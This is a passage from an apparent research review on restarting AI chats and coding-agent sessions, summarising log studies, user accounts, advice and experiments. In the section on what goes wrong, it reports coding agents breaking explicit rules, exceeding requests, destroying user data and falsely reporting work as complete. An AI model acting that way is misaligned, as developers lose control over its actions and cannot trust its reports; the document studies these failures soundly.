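Some developers clearly planned their restarts. One asked the AI to "create a prompt for the next chat to carry out all the next steps". Opening messages were about twice as long as later ones (1,003 characters against 499) and more often supplied background information. People could have been carrying material over from an earlier chat, or they could have been describing a new task. Requests to build something new were four times as common in opening messages as in later ones. Better evidence of restarts would be if sessions tended to end after several failed fixes and the next session began within minutes with the same request.

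### Plans and limits in the chat

Requests for documents made up 6.85% of the developers' messages. Many of these documents were plans, lists of requirements or progress reports, with names such as TODO.md and PROGRESS.md. Developers later told the AI to read a plan before starting work, or to check finished code against written requirements. Some wanted the documents for their own use. One asked the AI to record its changes in a progress file "for me to track", which would be easier to follow than a chat full of commands and code.

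Interviewees also describe keeping notes outside the chat, but here the AI writes them. That saves effort, but Tang and colleagues point out that a developer must now check whether the document reflects what they wanted and whether the AI followed it, as well as whether the code works. The 6.85% also includes ordinary documentation such as summaries and diagrams, so people asked for notes to keep a collaboration on track less often than that.

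Another 6.14% of messages set rules for how the AI should behave. Some were strict, such as "only analyze; do not modify the code", and some told the AI when to stop and ask. Others gave it more freedom ("you decide"). These rules were slightly more common in opening messages (7.46%) than in later ones (5.90%). But sessions contain many more later messages, so about four in five of the rules came after the opening message. Some of these must have been new rules and others reminders, but the labels don't separate the two, so we can't use them to measure how often developers restate a rule. One developer was plainly repeating themselves when they asked why the AI wasn't following a file of their preferences "right now".

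### What goes wrong in coding sessions

Several of the same researchers then studied what developers complain about. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. Of these sessions, 14,789 came from SpecStory files like those in the earlier study, so the two studies overlap. The rest came from the first release of the dataset presented in *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026). Some developers worked in a code editor, and others used agents such as Claude Code from the command line, where agents usually do more work between messages.

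The researchers looked for misalignment, which they defined as a breakdown that the developer visibly corrected or objected to. A language model proposed 29,896 episodes, and a second pass reduced these to 16,118 by removing those the conversation didn't support. Two experts checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

| What the developer objected to | All episodes | In a code editor | On the command line |
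|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit rule or limit | 38.33% | 32.26% | 49.49% |
| Misreading what the developer wanted | 26.95% | 28.39% | 24.31% |
| Reporting its own work inaccurately | 22.58% | 20.36% | 26.66% |
| Writing faulty code | 17.82% | 22.89% | 8.49% |
| Misdiagnosing the project or the problem | 11.56% | 12.78% | 9.30% |
| Doing more than the developer asked | 10.20% | 11.50% | 7.80% |
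| Running a command incorrectly | 2.87% | 2.09% | 4.32% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because an episode could have several labels. The most common complaint was that an agent had broken an explicit rule. For example, agents marked tasks as done before the developer had approved them, or turned a small database change into a much larger one. In one case, a developer said the agent's changes had destroyed user data, and the agent then proposed changes that would have deleted the same accounts again.

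When agents reported inaccurately on their own work, they had usually declared something finished too early. One developer asked an agent to check item by item that a task was complete and working. The agent reported that all ten parts were in place, but the developer's next message contained an error from the feature the agent had just approved. A repeat-back check also relies on the agent's self-report.

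Tang and colleagues attributed 36.49% of episodes to the agent not following an instruction it had clearly received, and only 4.30% to earlier context that had not carried forward. If that is right, ignored instructions are much more common than lost ones, and moving a rule into a new session would often not be enough. But the causes are uncertain, because the researchers couldn't determine one in 26.85% of episodes and the labels matched expert judgement only 72% of the time. Chat logs also don't normally show what text the model received after compaction, so some instructions that look ignored may have been lost.

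Developers and agents visibly resolved 9.33% of episodes. In 91.49% of those, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.52%, and the agent corrected itself in 2.99%. Some of the other 90.67% may also have been resolved, because people tend to report a failure and then move on without mentioning that the next attempt worked. The share that needed a correction from the developer is high partly because a mistake the agent noticed and fixed before the developer objected would not normally count as an episode.

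### Trouble across sessions and over time

When one session contained misalignment, the next session in the same project did too in 51.9% of cases, compared with 33.6% after a session without misalignment. The same type of problem also tended to return, especially incorrectly run commands, which had a lift of 4.10.

Opening a new session doesn't remove every source of trouble. If an agent keeps using commands that don't work on the developer's computer, they still won't work after a restart, and faulty code stays in the project's files. But these figures don't show that restarts fail, since many of the new sessions may have been unrelated to the previous problem, and some projects are harder than others. Suppose that half of all projects have trouble in 63% of their sessions and the other half in 20%, and that no session affects the next. Trouble would still occur in about 53% of sessions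 that follow a troubled one and 34% of those that follow a good one, very close to the observed rates. Experiments are needed to show whether a restart improves the result.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per user message fell significantly, while broken rules and inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of those that remained. The share of broken rules can grow even when agents break fewer rules. For example, if the total falls from 100 episodes to 60 and broken rules fall from 35 to 27, their share rises from 35% to 45%. One explanation Tang and colleagues offer is that developers can train AI models to pass tests more easily than to respect a user's limits or report honestly.

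Part of the change may come from command-line agents becoming more common in the later months. Command-line sessions had fewer episodes per user message (0.051 against 0.132), so a shift towards them would lower the overall rate even if neither kind of agent improved. The evidence is stronger for the rise in broken rules, which was significant within both groups, than for the rise in inaccurate self-reports, which was significant in neither.

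### How often users step in

SWE-chat has grown since the misalignment study used it, and the September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions from 707 projects, with 229,000 user messages. Baumann and colleagues collected the sessions from developers who had installed a tool by Entire.io that records coding-agent sessions and links them to the code the developer eventually saved. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after it had finished. In Claude Code, the agent stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of turns.

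In one session, a developer asked the agent to update a README file, and the agent started running installation commands instead. The developer interrupted and sent the original request again, word for word. Users also tended to interrupt just as an agent finished planning and was about to start work, when they could check the plan before the agent changed any files. Claude Code's action for leaving planning mode came immediately before 14.7% of interruptions, although it made up only 0.1% of all agent actions.

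Pushback is a much broader category than misalignment, so pushback on nearly half of all turns doesn't mean the agent failed half the time. In the misalignment study, command-line sessions, most of which came from an earlier version of SWE-chat, had about one episode of misalignment for every 20 user messages. Its researchers grouped several objections to the same problem into one episode and discarded claims without clear evidence. Baumann and colleagues labelled each message separately and counted messages that added missing information or redirected the approach as pushback. A developer who asks for something different after seeing a first version is pushing back, but may have had no complaint about the agent. The language model that rated whole sessions scored 87.5% of them at least 50 out of 100 for success.

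### What the logs leave out

Many dissatisfied users never complain. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had language models label 100,000 English WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The models found failures in 63% of them. In 79% of the failures, the user gave no overt sign that anything had gone wrong. The most common type was "the walkaway", in which the conversation ends abruptly and without explanation.

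A user who leaves a conversation may have given up, found the answer elsewhere or opened a new chat to try again. A researcher who sees only that conversation can't tell which happened. Some users may also have been satisfied without saying so, although the labelling model had to judge from other signs whether the answer had failed. Most of the conversations had only one user message, which left users little opportunity to complain. The share of invisible failures was lower in longer conversations, at 50%.

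The researchers also had newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer 2,000 of the single-message requests. These models failed much less often, but the great majority of their failures were still invisible. The test is good evidence that the answers had improved, but weak evidence about how users behave now, because no user saw the new answers.

People who complain are not typical users. In *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), Potts and Sudhof compared WildChat users by how skilfully they seemed to use AI. Failures occurred in 64% of conversations by the most fluent users and 24% of those by the least fluent. But 59% of the most fluent users' failures were visible, compared with 12% for the least fluent. Fluent users took on harder tasks and questioned more answers. The comparison is partly circular, because a model rated fluency from the same conversations and counted repeated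 refinement as a sign of it. Even so, a study that looks for pushback will miss people who accept a poor answer or leave.

The coding logs have a similar gap. A session may never reach the SWE-chat dataset if the developer throws away everything the agent did, because the tool publishes sessions along with saved code. A developer who abandons a bad session and succeeds in a new one may therefore leave a record of only the second. This could inflate the success ratings, which averaged 73.2 out of 100 in the recorded sessions. Baumann and colleagues calculated that if 20% of all sessions, recorded or not, were missing for this reason and each scored zero, the true average would be 58.6.

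Most chat logs also leave out edits made by hand. A developer who fixes a line of code, or a writer who rewrites a paragraph in Word, has corrected the AI without sending a message. SWE-chat captures some of these edits because it compares what the agent wrote with what the developer saved. Only 59.4% of the agents' code remained in the saved version, and people had deleted most of the rest. In a manual check of 100 of these deletions, 92 had not reappeared anywhere in the saved version. The SpecStory files have no equivalent record, and they don't reliably show when a user rejected a change or had the AI regenerate an answer.

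Even a complete log would not show why someone did something. It might show that a developer closed one session at 4:00 p.m. and opened another at 4:05, but the reason could be a muddled conversation, a usage limit or a coffee break. Interviewers can ask people for their reasons, but only a few people at a time.

Most of the coding logs come from people who chose to make them public. They tend to be early adopters, and many work alone on small or recent projects. About 16% of the sessions in SWE-chat come from Entire.io's own project. Developers at companies with private code are largely absent, and their habits may differ, for instance if colleagues review their work or an employer sets the rules. The Claude.ai sample does not rely on volunteers, because Anthropic drew it at random from its consumer chat service, but it covers only one company's product and leaves out coding agents.

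## First-hand accounts and published advice

People who write about their own AI projects often explain why they restarted or kept notes, which logs don't record. Their accounts also describe a practice in more detail than a survey can. But they come from people who thought their story was worth publishing, so they can't be used to estimate how common a habit is.

### A mathematical search with a progress file

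In *Claude's Cycles*, Knuth (2026) describes how his friend Filip Stappers gave Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem. The problem concerns a network of *m*³ points with three arrows leaving each one. The task is to find a method that works for any *m* above 2 and divides all the arrows into three loops, each passing through every point exactly once.

Stappers told Claude to update a file called plan.md after every test program, with "no exceptions", before starting the next. About an hour into the session, at its 31st exploration, Claude found a construction for odd values of *m*. Stappers tested it for every odd *m* from 3 to 101, and Knuth proved that it always works. Claude found the construction by going back to a solution from exploration 20 and noticing a pattern in it. A record of past attempts is useful for this, although Knuth doesn't say whether Claude took the old solution from the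 file or from the conversation.

The practice worked less smoothly than the result suggests. Stappers had to remind Claude to document its progress after every two or three test programs, which would be 10 to 15 reminders over 31 explorations. He also had to restart several times when Claude stopped on random errors, and he lost some earlier search results. Someone reading a log might mistake these restarts for attempts to escape a muddled conversation.

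Stappers then asked Claude to continue with even values of *m*. After a while it seemed stuck, and eventually it could no longer write and run its test programs correctly, so he stopped. This resembles the decline users complain about in long sessions, but the even case was also harder. A few days later, another attempt lasting about four hours produced only a partial solution. Other people soon solved the even case with the help of newer GPT models.

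### A thriller of 6,000 messages

*The locked chat* (EshAlora, 2026) describes a dark thriller that a player began with Claude models in August 2026. The story ran in a single chat, which grew to more than 6,000 messages and went through at least six compactions. After the September 29 compaction, Claude Opus 5.5 picked up the current scene but lacked events from a few scenes earlier, and it filled one gap with a wrong guess. When the player asked what it could see, it said it had only a brief summary and its own note files.

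Claude can normally look up the older messages, but here both ways failed. The file that should have held the full conversation began at 3:53 that morning, the time of the compaction. The tool for reading past chats returned a notice that a safety classifier had flagged the chat. So the player retold the important events and the model wrote them down. Retelling works only for gaps the player notices, and the wrong guess shows how a plausible invention can hide one.

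The player had also given the model short rules, called anchors, to read before every turn. On September 21, the player asked why the model was showing its reasoning "and not the anchors". A safety filter stopped the reply, apparently because it misclassified the question as an attempt to extract the model's reasoning. EshAlora suspects that this false alarm locked the chat's history, which would have cut off the model's access to the story. The chat's search index stops about 15 minutes before the false alarm, but EshAlora can't confirm the connection.

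EshAlora checked much of this against a data export, so the account of what happened is unusually reliable. The cause of the missing file is less certain. An unflagged chat kept its whole transcript through a compaction, but that compaction came after the app was redesigned, and the redesign could also explain the difference.

### A fresh session for each task

*Vibing a Non-Trivial Ghostty Feature* (Hashimoto, 2025) publishes every AI session used to build unobtrusive update notices for Ghostty, a terminal program. The work took 16 sessions, about eight hours and $15.98 in AI costs. The first session covered only the visual design, and many of the later ones had a single small job, such as moving some functions to another file. Hashimoto usually saves a plan in a file such as spec.md for use in later sessions, but the prompts quoted from this project mostly name the code files to work on,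 so the code itself was much of the record of progress.

Fresh sessions did not solve the hardest problem, which was that the update notice disappeared in some window styles. The agent failed to fix this in the first session, and failed again when Hashimoto tried four increasingly specific prompts in new sessions. The solution was to change the design and put the notice in the bottom corner of those windows. Old text in the transcript was probably not the main obstacle, since the agent still failed without it.

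Kapetanovic, Duricic and colleagues (2026), in *A Phased Workflow for Operating LLM-Based Coding Agents*, turn the same habit into a procedure. Their team at Infobip, a communications company, works in four phases:

1. **Research.** The developer and the agent explore the problem, while the developer withholds opinions so as not to steer the agent. They write the checked findings in a document.
2. **Planning.** They discuss an approach, and the developer reduces the discussion to the decisions that survived. This document replaces the conversation.
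3. **Task definition.** Each task gets a goal, a list of relevant code, conditions for acceptance and a way to test it. The team splits any task too large for one session.
4. **Implementation.** Each task runs in a fresh session, which loads the standing instructions and the task definition.

A task registry stores the status of each task, a log records actions and failures, and the version-control program Git stores the code. If a session breaks off, a new one reads these records and either resumes or undoes the unfinished work. This system would have helped Stappers, provided the agent kept the log up to date. When a task is badly defined, the developer rewrites the definition instead of patching the code.

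The paper explains the method well enough for another team to copy it, but reports no success rates. Kapetanovic and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners can't yet measure whether such a workflow beats simply handing the agent the job. The workflow combines fresh sessions with careful planning, testing and human review, any of which might improve the code by itself. The Ghostty case has the same problem, because Hashimoto also wrote and restructured a good deal of code by hand. To isolate the effect of fresh sessions, someone would have to repeat the work without them and keep everything else the same.

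People also restart for their own benefit. A developer writing on slhck.info (2026) used compaction a lot at first, but could not easily see what the summary had kept or discarded. Written handoffs were easier to inspect and gave the developer a natural point to question the work or change direction. In each handoff, the agent writes down the goal, the work done, the important files, the current state and the next steps. The developer added a list of "undocumented gotchas", meaning dead ends and constraints the agent discovered that appear nowhere in the code. A short summary on a Trello board helps the developer pick up the task after two or three days away.

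### The marker rule

Some programmers add a harmless instruction to their rules file so they notice when the agent stops following it. The newsletter AI But Easy calls this the "Mr. Tinkleberry" trick and suggests having Claude call the user "Captain" in every response. A blogger at adipod.pages.dev (2026) found the idea on the forum Hacker News and uses an old Twitter handle. Both treat a missing name as a sign that the model has lost or stopped reading the file.

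Augmented Coding Patterns' *Context Markers* describes a more informative version that uses emojis. A four-leaf clover at the start of a reply means the agent has read the ground rules, and a check mark means it has also taken on the role of committing code. Each set of instructions adds its own symbol, so the user can see which sets are active.

Markers are particularly useful for checking whether a file loads at all. In *Agent replies before reading the rules*, a thread on the Cursor code editor's forum, a user had told the agent to introduce itself as "Maximus Foobius" at the start of every reply. The greeting appeared only when the rules file was open in a tab, because the user had put the rules in a second file that the agent didn't read on its own.

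Later in a session, a marker such as the user's name is harder to interpret. A missing name suggests a problem, but doesn't show whether the model lost the rules or ignored them. A name that still appears is weaker evidence that the rules are working, because the model can greet the user correctly and break a more demanding rule in the next sentence. It might also copy the greeting from its own earlier replies after losing the rules.

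AgentsRoom's *The Canary Trick* claims that the name usually disappears a turn or two before the model starts inventing things, but gives no data. The company sells a program for supervising several agents that includes a version of the check. If an agent doesn't update its status line for two turns in a row, the program shows a warning and offers a restart.

Users can often check whether an AI follows a rule that matters, instead of checking a substitute rule. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), a study of instructions for coding agents, recommends rules whose results are visible in the files an agent changes, such as naming conventions. Users can't tell from those files whether an agent followed an instruction to think carefully before editing.

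### When to restart

Restarting is now standard advice. The University of Delaware's *Conversations* course notes tell students to be "biased toward starting fresh". They also recommend that students paste in changed code instead of referring to "the function I sent earlier", and occasionally summarise their understanding so the model can correct it. Slides for a 2026 course at UT Austin list "Reset" among six ways to control coding agents, along with plans, tests and code review.

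Magazines give similar instructions to the general public. In *Chats beschleunigen*, an October 2026 article in the Swiss magazine PCtipp, Scherrer provides a ready-made handoff prompt for ChatGPT and advises readers to check the resulting summary for missing details.

The newsletter Product Talk's *Context Rot* suggests restarting with a summary once a chat exceeds about 15 messages. The web magazine SitePoint, the programming site Code with Andrea and the newsletter rickhigh give other signals for when to restart a coding agent.

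| When to start a new session | Who recommends it |
|---|---|
| The topic changes | University of Delaware, Product Talk |
| The model misunderstood the first message, and several turns went on corrections | University of Delaware |
| The chat has become long | University of Delaware; Product Talk (about 15 messages) |
| The agent loses more than one requirement or goes in circles | SitePoint |
| The plan is finished and coding is about to begin | rickhigh |
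| A new task or work item begins | Code with Andrea, Kapetanovic and colleagues |
| The marker disappears | AgentsRoom |

The 15-message limit is easy to apply but crude. At 500 tokens an exchange, 15 exchanges use 7,500 tokens, less than 4% of a 200,000-token window. With a coding agent, a single test log can use 20,000 tokens, according to slhck.info. Rules based on the task, such as starting a new conversation once the plan is finished, give the user some reason to think the old text is no longer needed.

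Personal experience can make any of these rules look better than it is. Product Talk reports, from trial and error, that starting a new conversation often fixed bugs that an agent on the programming service Replit had repeatedly failed to fix. But if every attempt had a 40% chance of success, in an old chat or a new one, someone who restarted after three failures would still have a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²) of fixing the bug within two more attempts, and might well credit the restart.

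Repetition does not make the advice more reliable either, because many articles pass on the same few studies or anecdotes. The spread of the Mr. Tinkleberry example suggests this.

### Advice to keep the conversation going

Some experienced users disagree about whether to keep the planning conversation when coding starts. Tane (2026), in *How I Use Claude Code*, researches, plans and writes code in one long session and reports no decline in performance after the context window is half full. By the time coding starts, the model has read the relevant files and received one to six rounds of comments on its plan. rickhigh would discard that conversation because the rejected options in it are "pure noise" for an agent that only has to carry out the plan. Neither compares the two approaches. Which works better may depend on whether the planning conversation contains useful information missing from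 the written plan.

Better models have led some people to drop their workarounds. In *What Changed Since May* (steipete.me, 2025), the programmer Peter Steinberger writes that he used to be careful to start a new session for each task, until GPT-5.2 made this unnecessary. He found that work often went faster with a fuller context because the model had already loaded many of the files. In one case, an agent spent over five hours converting part of a program to another language, through several compactions, and succeeded where older models had failed. Since the task was the same, the improvement probably came more from the model than from Steinberger's habits.

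In *Codex-maxxing* (jxnl.co, 2026), Jason Liu describes keeping "megathreads" for important work and compacting them for months to avoid recreating old decisions and preferences. Returning to an old thread after a long pause can cost more than starting a short one, because the provider has probably stopped caching the old thread's text. Without a long pause, the old thread may be cheaper. In *Context Engineering in 2026* (2026), Bouchard, Solano and Vaid report tests with an AI tutor in which they found that keeping the history can be cheaper than compacting it.

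OpenAI's *Codex-maxxing for long-running work* also recommends long threads for work that users expect to revisit. It shares its title and a sample spoken request with Liu's post, so the two are not independent endorsements. OpenAI also sells the tokens that long threads consume.

The two camps agree more about keeping notes than about how to use chats. Tane keeps the plan in a file that compaction can't alter, Steinberger keeps documentation in each project, and Liu has the agent record decisions in a folder of notes and reviews the changes. TechRadar's *I stopped starting every ChatGPT conversation from scratch* likewise recommends reusable prompts and reference documents, which would also make a new chat easier to start. *One context file carried a redesign across eight AI sessions* (2026) describes a file that replaced daily re-explanation.

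People may keep restarting even as models improve, because some of the benefits are for the user. In July 2026, the developer behind slhck.info was using newer models than Steinberger had but still preferred handoffs, partly because each one was a chance to stop and look at the work.

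## Experiments on starting again

When a user restarts with a rewritten request, the model receives the whole request in one message, without its earlier replies, and makes a fresh attempt. Any of these changes could improve the answer. Researchers can partly separate their effects by giving a model the same task in different forms and having it answer many times.

### One task in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) reported the best-known test in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, which first appeared in 2025. They split complete tasks from existing benchmarks into pieces. One maths problem asks how long Jay needs to collect 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the other details one at a time in later messages.

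A second model, GPT-4o-mini, played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The conversation ended when the assistant answered correctly or the pieces ran out, and the assistant's best answer counted. This scoring favoured conversations over single-message tasks, which allowed only one attempt.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including Python functions, database queries and summaries. They ran every instruction ten times in each format, more than 200,000 conversations in total. On average, scores were 39% lower when the model received the task in pieces than when it received the original instruction. GPT-4.1's score, for example, fell from 96.6% to 72.6% on Python and from 93.0% to 46.0% on database queries.

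The researchers also sent the pieces together as a bulleted list in a single message. Models kept 95.1% of their original score on this version, so the cutting and rewording did little damage. Long transcripts didn't cause the problem either, since most tasks fitted within 8,000 tokens. In a smaller test with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, splitting a task into just two pieces was enough to hurt performance.

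Models often answered before they had the information they needed, then built on that answer. On the maths and Python tasks, scores averaged 30.9 when the first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4 when it came in the last fifth. But in translation, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did about as well when they received a document two sentences at a time as when they received it all at once, probably because new sentences rarely require changes to the earlier translation.

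### Lost ability and lost reliability

Laban and colleagues split the drop into a loss of ability and a rise in unreliability. They measured ability by a model's 90th-percentile score over repeated runs of the same instruction, roughly its best performance, and unreliability by the gap between its 90th-percentile and 10th-percentile scores. In conversations, ability fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The gap between a model's good and bad runs on the same instruction was about 50 points.

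Whether another attempt is worthwhile depends on how a model's failures are spread across tasks. A model that averages 60% might solve the same six tasks out of ten every time and never solve the other four, which would make trying again useless. Or it might solve every task in six attempts out of ten, so that after a failure, a second attempt would have a 60% chance of succeeding. The results were closer to the second case, so Laban and colleagues advise users to start a new conversation when one goes badly, and to gather their requirements into a single message first.

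### Repeating the request in the same chat

A user could also restate everything without leaving the chat. Laban and colleagues tried two versions of this on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces joined in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, then a recap of all of them | 66.5 | 76.6 |
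| Each turn repeats all the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The recap contained a statement that the model's earlier answers were wrong, a list of every requirement and a request to try again. It recovered about half of the loss. The joined-up message contained the same requirements without the old conversation, and GPT-4o scored 14 points higher with it than with the recap. This is the closest the study comes to comparing a full restatement in the old chat with one in a new chat.

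### Newer models

Those results are for models from 2025 and earlier. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports a rerun on models from GPT-5 onward, in which the average drop was 33%. Some lost only 10% to 20% on Python.

Li, Fu and colleagues (2027), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran the same kind of test on five models, scoring answers from 0 to 1. Scores were lower when the instruction came in pieces than when it was complete, by 0.137 for GPT-5.6 Luna, 0.164 for Grok 4.5, 0.193 for GPT-4o, 0.211 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.224 for Qwen3-14B. Luna's drop was 29% smaller than that of GPT-4o, a much older model. Grok scored highest on complete instructions but did not have the smallest drop, so the best model on single messages does not necessarily lose the least in conversation.

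The loss can also be much smaller. Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, gave ten models a search system and factual questions that required several documents to answer. Splitting the questions lowered scores by 11.7% on average. One model, Gemma 4 31B, lost less than one point out of 100, although its results varied nearly twice as much from run to run.

Their study also found that a joined-up request can score lower than the conversation it replaces. With keyword search, the original question scored 36.5, the conversation 30.0 and the joined-up message 24.8. The list of clues made a poor search query, and the conversation gave the system several more chances to search. Someone who restarts a chat that relies on search may do better to write a proper question than to paste in a list.

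In all the tests above, the user adds information but never takes any back. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on dialogues in which users revise or withdraw requests. The models produced significantly fewer fully correct solutions than when they received the final request in one message. Supplying the correct final version of the request within the dialogue narrowed the gap but didn't close it.

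Researchers disagree about what causes the drop. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes it to misunderstanding between user and model rather than to unreliable models. It reports large improvements when a separate model rewrites the user's messages as explicit instructions. That supports the advice to write a clearer request, but it doesn't show whether the old replies also do harm.

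### Leaving out the assistant's replies

To find out, researchers use assistant omission, an experimental condition that removes the assistant's earlier messages and keeps only the user's. Let *U* be everything the user has written so far and *A* everything the assistant has replied. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* expresses the idea behind omission as an inequality:

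P(correct | *U*, *A*) < P(correct | *U*)

A model can be less likely to answer correctly when it receives both sides of the transcript than when it receives only the user's side. This may seem odd, because a perfect reasoner could ignore any useless text. The claim is about averages, and it can fail for particular conversations and whole types of task.

The snowball problem shows how an old answer can do harm. The replies here are invented, but the arithmetic is real.

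1. The user has said that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60. The assistant answers 60 ÷ 20 = 3 hours, which is correct so far.
2. The user adds that two snowballs melt every 15 minutes, or eight an hour.
3. With the full transcript, the assistant adjusts its old answer. In three hours, 24 snowballs melt, and replacing them takes 24 ÷ 20 = 1.2 hours, so it answers 4.2 hours. This is wrong, because snowballs keep melting during the extra 1.2 hours.
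4. With assistant omission, the model has no earlier answer to adjust. It works from the user's facts: Jay gains 20 − 8 = 12 snowballs an hour, so he needs 60 ÷ 12 = 5 hours.

Li and colleagues tested this on 2,973 completed conversations by replacing every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and having the model write its final answer again. The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a small gain compared with the gaps of 0.137 to 0.224 that splitting the task had caused.

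The average effect was small because large gains and losses partly cancelled out. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, the change turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures. It raised scores by 0.223 on tasks that required calls to other software, but lowered them by 0.133 on Python tasks. DeepSeek V3.2 did worse overall without its old replies.

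Some of the rescued answers might have improved on any second attempt. To test this, Li and colleagues had Qwen3-14B answer again in 40 conversations, both with and without its old replies. Removing the replies raised the score by 0.358 more than answering again with them in place. The researchers had chosen conversations that had gone badly, so the size of this gain doesn't apply to conversations in general, but it shows that a second attempt alone doesn't explain all of the improvement.

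The researchers also replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone badly. In 63.7% of them, at least one replacement improved the result, but most individual replacements changed nothing. A reply's recency barely predicted whether it was harmful, so a user who deletes only the last few messages may miss the one that matters. *Context Branching for LLM Conversations* (2025) tested going back to a clean point and branching from there in 30 deliberately polluted scenarios. The model received 58.1% less text, but overall quality improved by only 2.5%.

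### Omission in real conversations

The cut-up tasks are designed so that the user's messages contain everything the model needs, which isn't always true of real chats. Huang and colleagues therefore tested omitting history from real conversations in two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM. Four models, the strongest of them GPT-5.2, wrote the next reply with different amounts of history, and GPT-5 judged which reply was better.

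Omitting the assistant's messages reduced quality modestly, and replies stayed on topic about as often as with the full history. Removing the entire history, as a user does by opening a new chat and typing only the next message, reduced quality substantially. The user's earlier messages are therefore worth carrying into a new chat.

Omission did so little damage partly because 36.4% of follow-up messages were self-contained, meaning the model could answer them without any earlier text. Others needed only the user's earlier messages. But some were referential, meaning they depended on the assistant's replies. For example, one user asked for citations and then complained that "the second one is not working".

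*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* repeated the test and sorted the messages by type. Omission helped when users asked for something new or gave feedback on the last answer. It hurt when they carried on without commenting on the answer, because they were often building on that answer. A new request is therefore a better time to restart than the middle of a draft.

A weakness of the evidence from real chats is that Huang and colleagues mostly used the replies stored in the datasets, so each model was given another model's words. When they gave each model its own replies instead, leaving those replies out often worked about as well as keeping the full transcript.

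### Rebuilding the request

Instead of just deleting the assistant's replies, a person who restarts can do better by writing down what they now want and keeping any work that was right. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* presents a method that automates this, called Agentic Conversation Context Curation (AC3). A separate model first writes a single up-to-date request from the user's messages alone, because a summary of the assistant's replies can carry their errors over. It then compares the assistant's work with that request. If it finds a serious problem, the program replaces the conversation with the new request, a note of the work that was right, and the user's latest message.

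On Python tasks split into parts, this kind of reset raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy from 15.8% to 64.4%. Omission alone raised it to 73.7%, and the combined message raised it to 68.4%. These figures exaggerate the benefit for ordinary tasks, because the researchers picked tasks that the model most often failed when given the full transcript.

Results on complete sets of tasks are a better guide. In the database test, which here used a different small model, GPT-5.4-mini, the full transcript scored 56.1%, the joined-up message 63.6%, omission 69.2% and the reset 75.7%. On Python, the reset scored 92.0% and the full transcript 83.0%. These improvements are useful but far smaller than fourfold. The Python result contrasts with Li and colleagues' finding that blanking the old replies worsened results on code. The two studies used different models, and AC3 supplies a rewritten request where Li and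 colleagues left only a placeholder.

For real chats, the evidence for AC3 depends on the judge. A GPT-5-mini judge preferred one version of the reset to the full transcript in 83.8% of comparisons, but in another check, three other judges preferred plain omission to a reset on the same responses.

### When the assistant's side holds the facts

Omitting the assistant's turns fails completely when the facts needed for the next step appear only there. The same study tested a customer-service agent that solves phone problems by running diagnostic checks, and the results of those checks appear only in the agent's turns.

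| What the agent received | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Kimi-K2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 68.4% | 70.2% | 78.9% |
| Best AC3 method | 57.9% | 57.9% | 71.9% |
| User's messages only | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the agent had only the user's messages, it lost each result as soon as it fetched it and repeated its checks until it ran out of steps. AC3 avoided this by recording the results, but no version of it beat the full transcript. The best version scored 7 to 12 points lower, a gap small enough to be chance.

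An ordinary restart would not cause a score as low as 0%. Omission deletes the results at every turn, while opening a new session loses them only once, and the agent can then rerun the checks and keep what it finds. Rerunning them still takes time, and some actions, such as sending an email or taking a payment, shouldn't happen twice.

Between these extremes, the results were mixed. When the user and the model exchanged natural follow-ups on maths and programming problems, scores with the reset and with the full transcript differed by at most three problems out of 40 for each of three models.

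### Eight changes to one program

A long programming conversation can go wrong even when the model has access to every requirement. In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked six models to write 542 small Python programs and then change each one seven times. They requested additions such as input checks, support for numbers written as text, and caching, and told the models to keep everything that already worked. After every turn, they reran the original tests.

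Between 40% and 73% of the programs, depending on the model, passed fewer tests at the end than at the start. The researchers examined 384 failures by hand. In 55.7%, new code conflicted with earlier requirements, for example when an input check rejected values the program was supposed to accept. Only 21.1% involved a forgotten or half-remembered requirement.

That explains why reminders helped only a little. When each new request began with a recap of the earlier ones, DeepSeek-V3's final pass rate rose from 75.8% to 80.1%. In another setup, if a change caused more tests to fail, the program gave the model the last working version and asked it to make the change again. This raised the pass rate to 87.9%, and adding the recap brought no further gain.

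Both gains are somewhat inflated because DeepSeek-V3 happened to start about 3.5 points higher in those runs. The second method also checked code with the same tests the researchers used for scoring, so someone with incomplete tests should expect a smaller gain. Still, Ma and colleagues found a similar pattern with the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B, which rose from 31.6% to 35.8% with recaps and to 47.3% with checks. For code, going back to a version that worked seems to help more than repeating the rules.

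### Restarting a coding agent partway through

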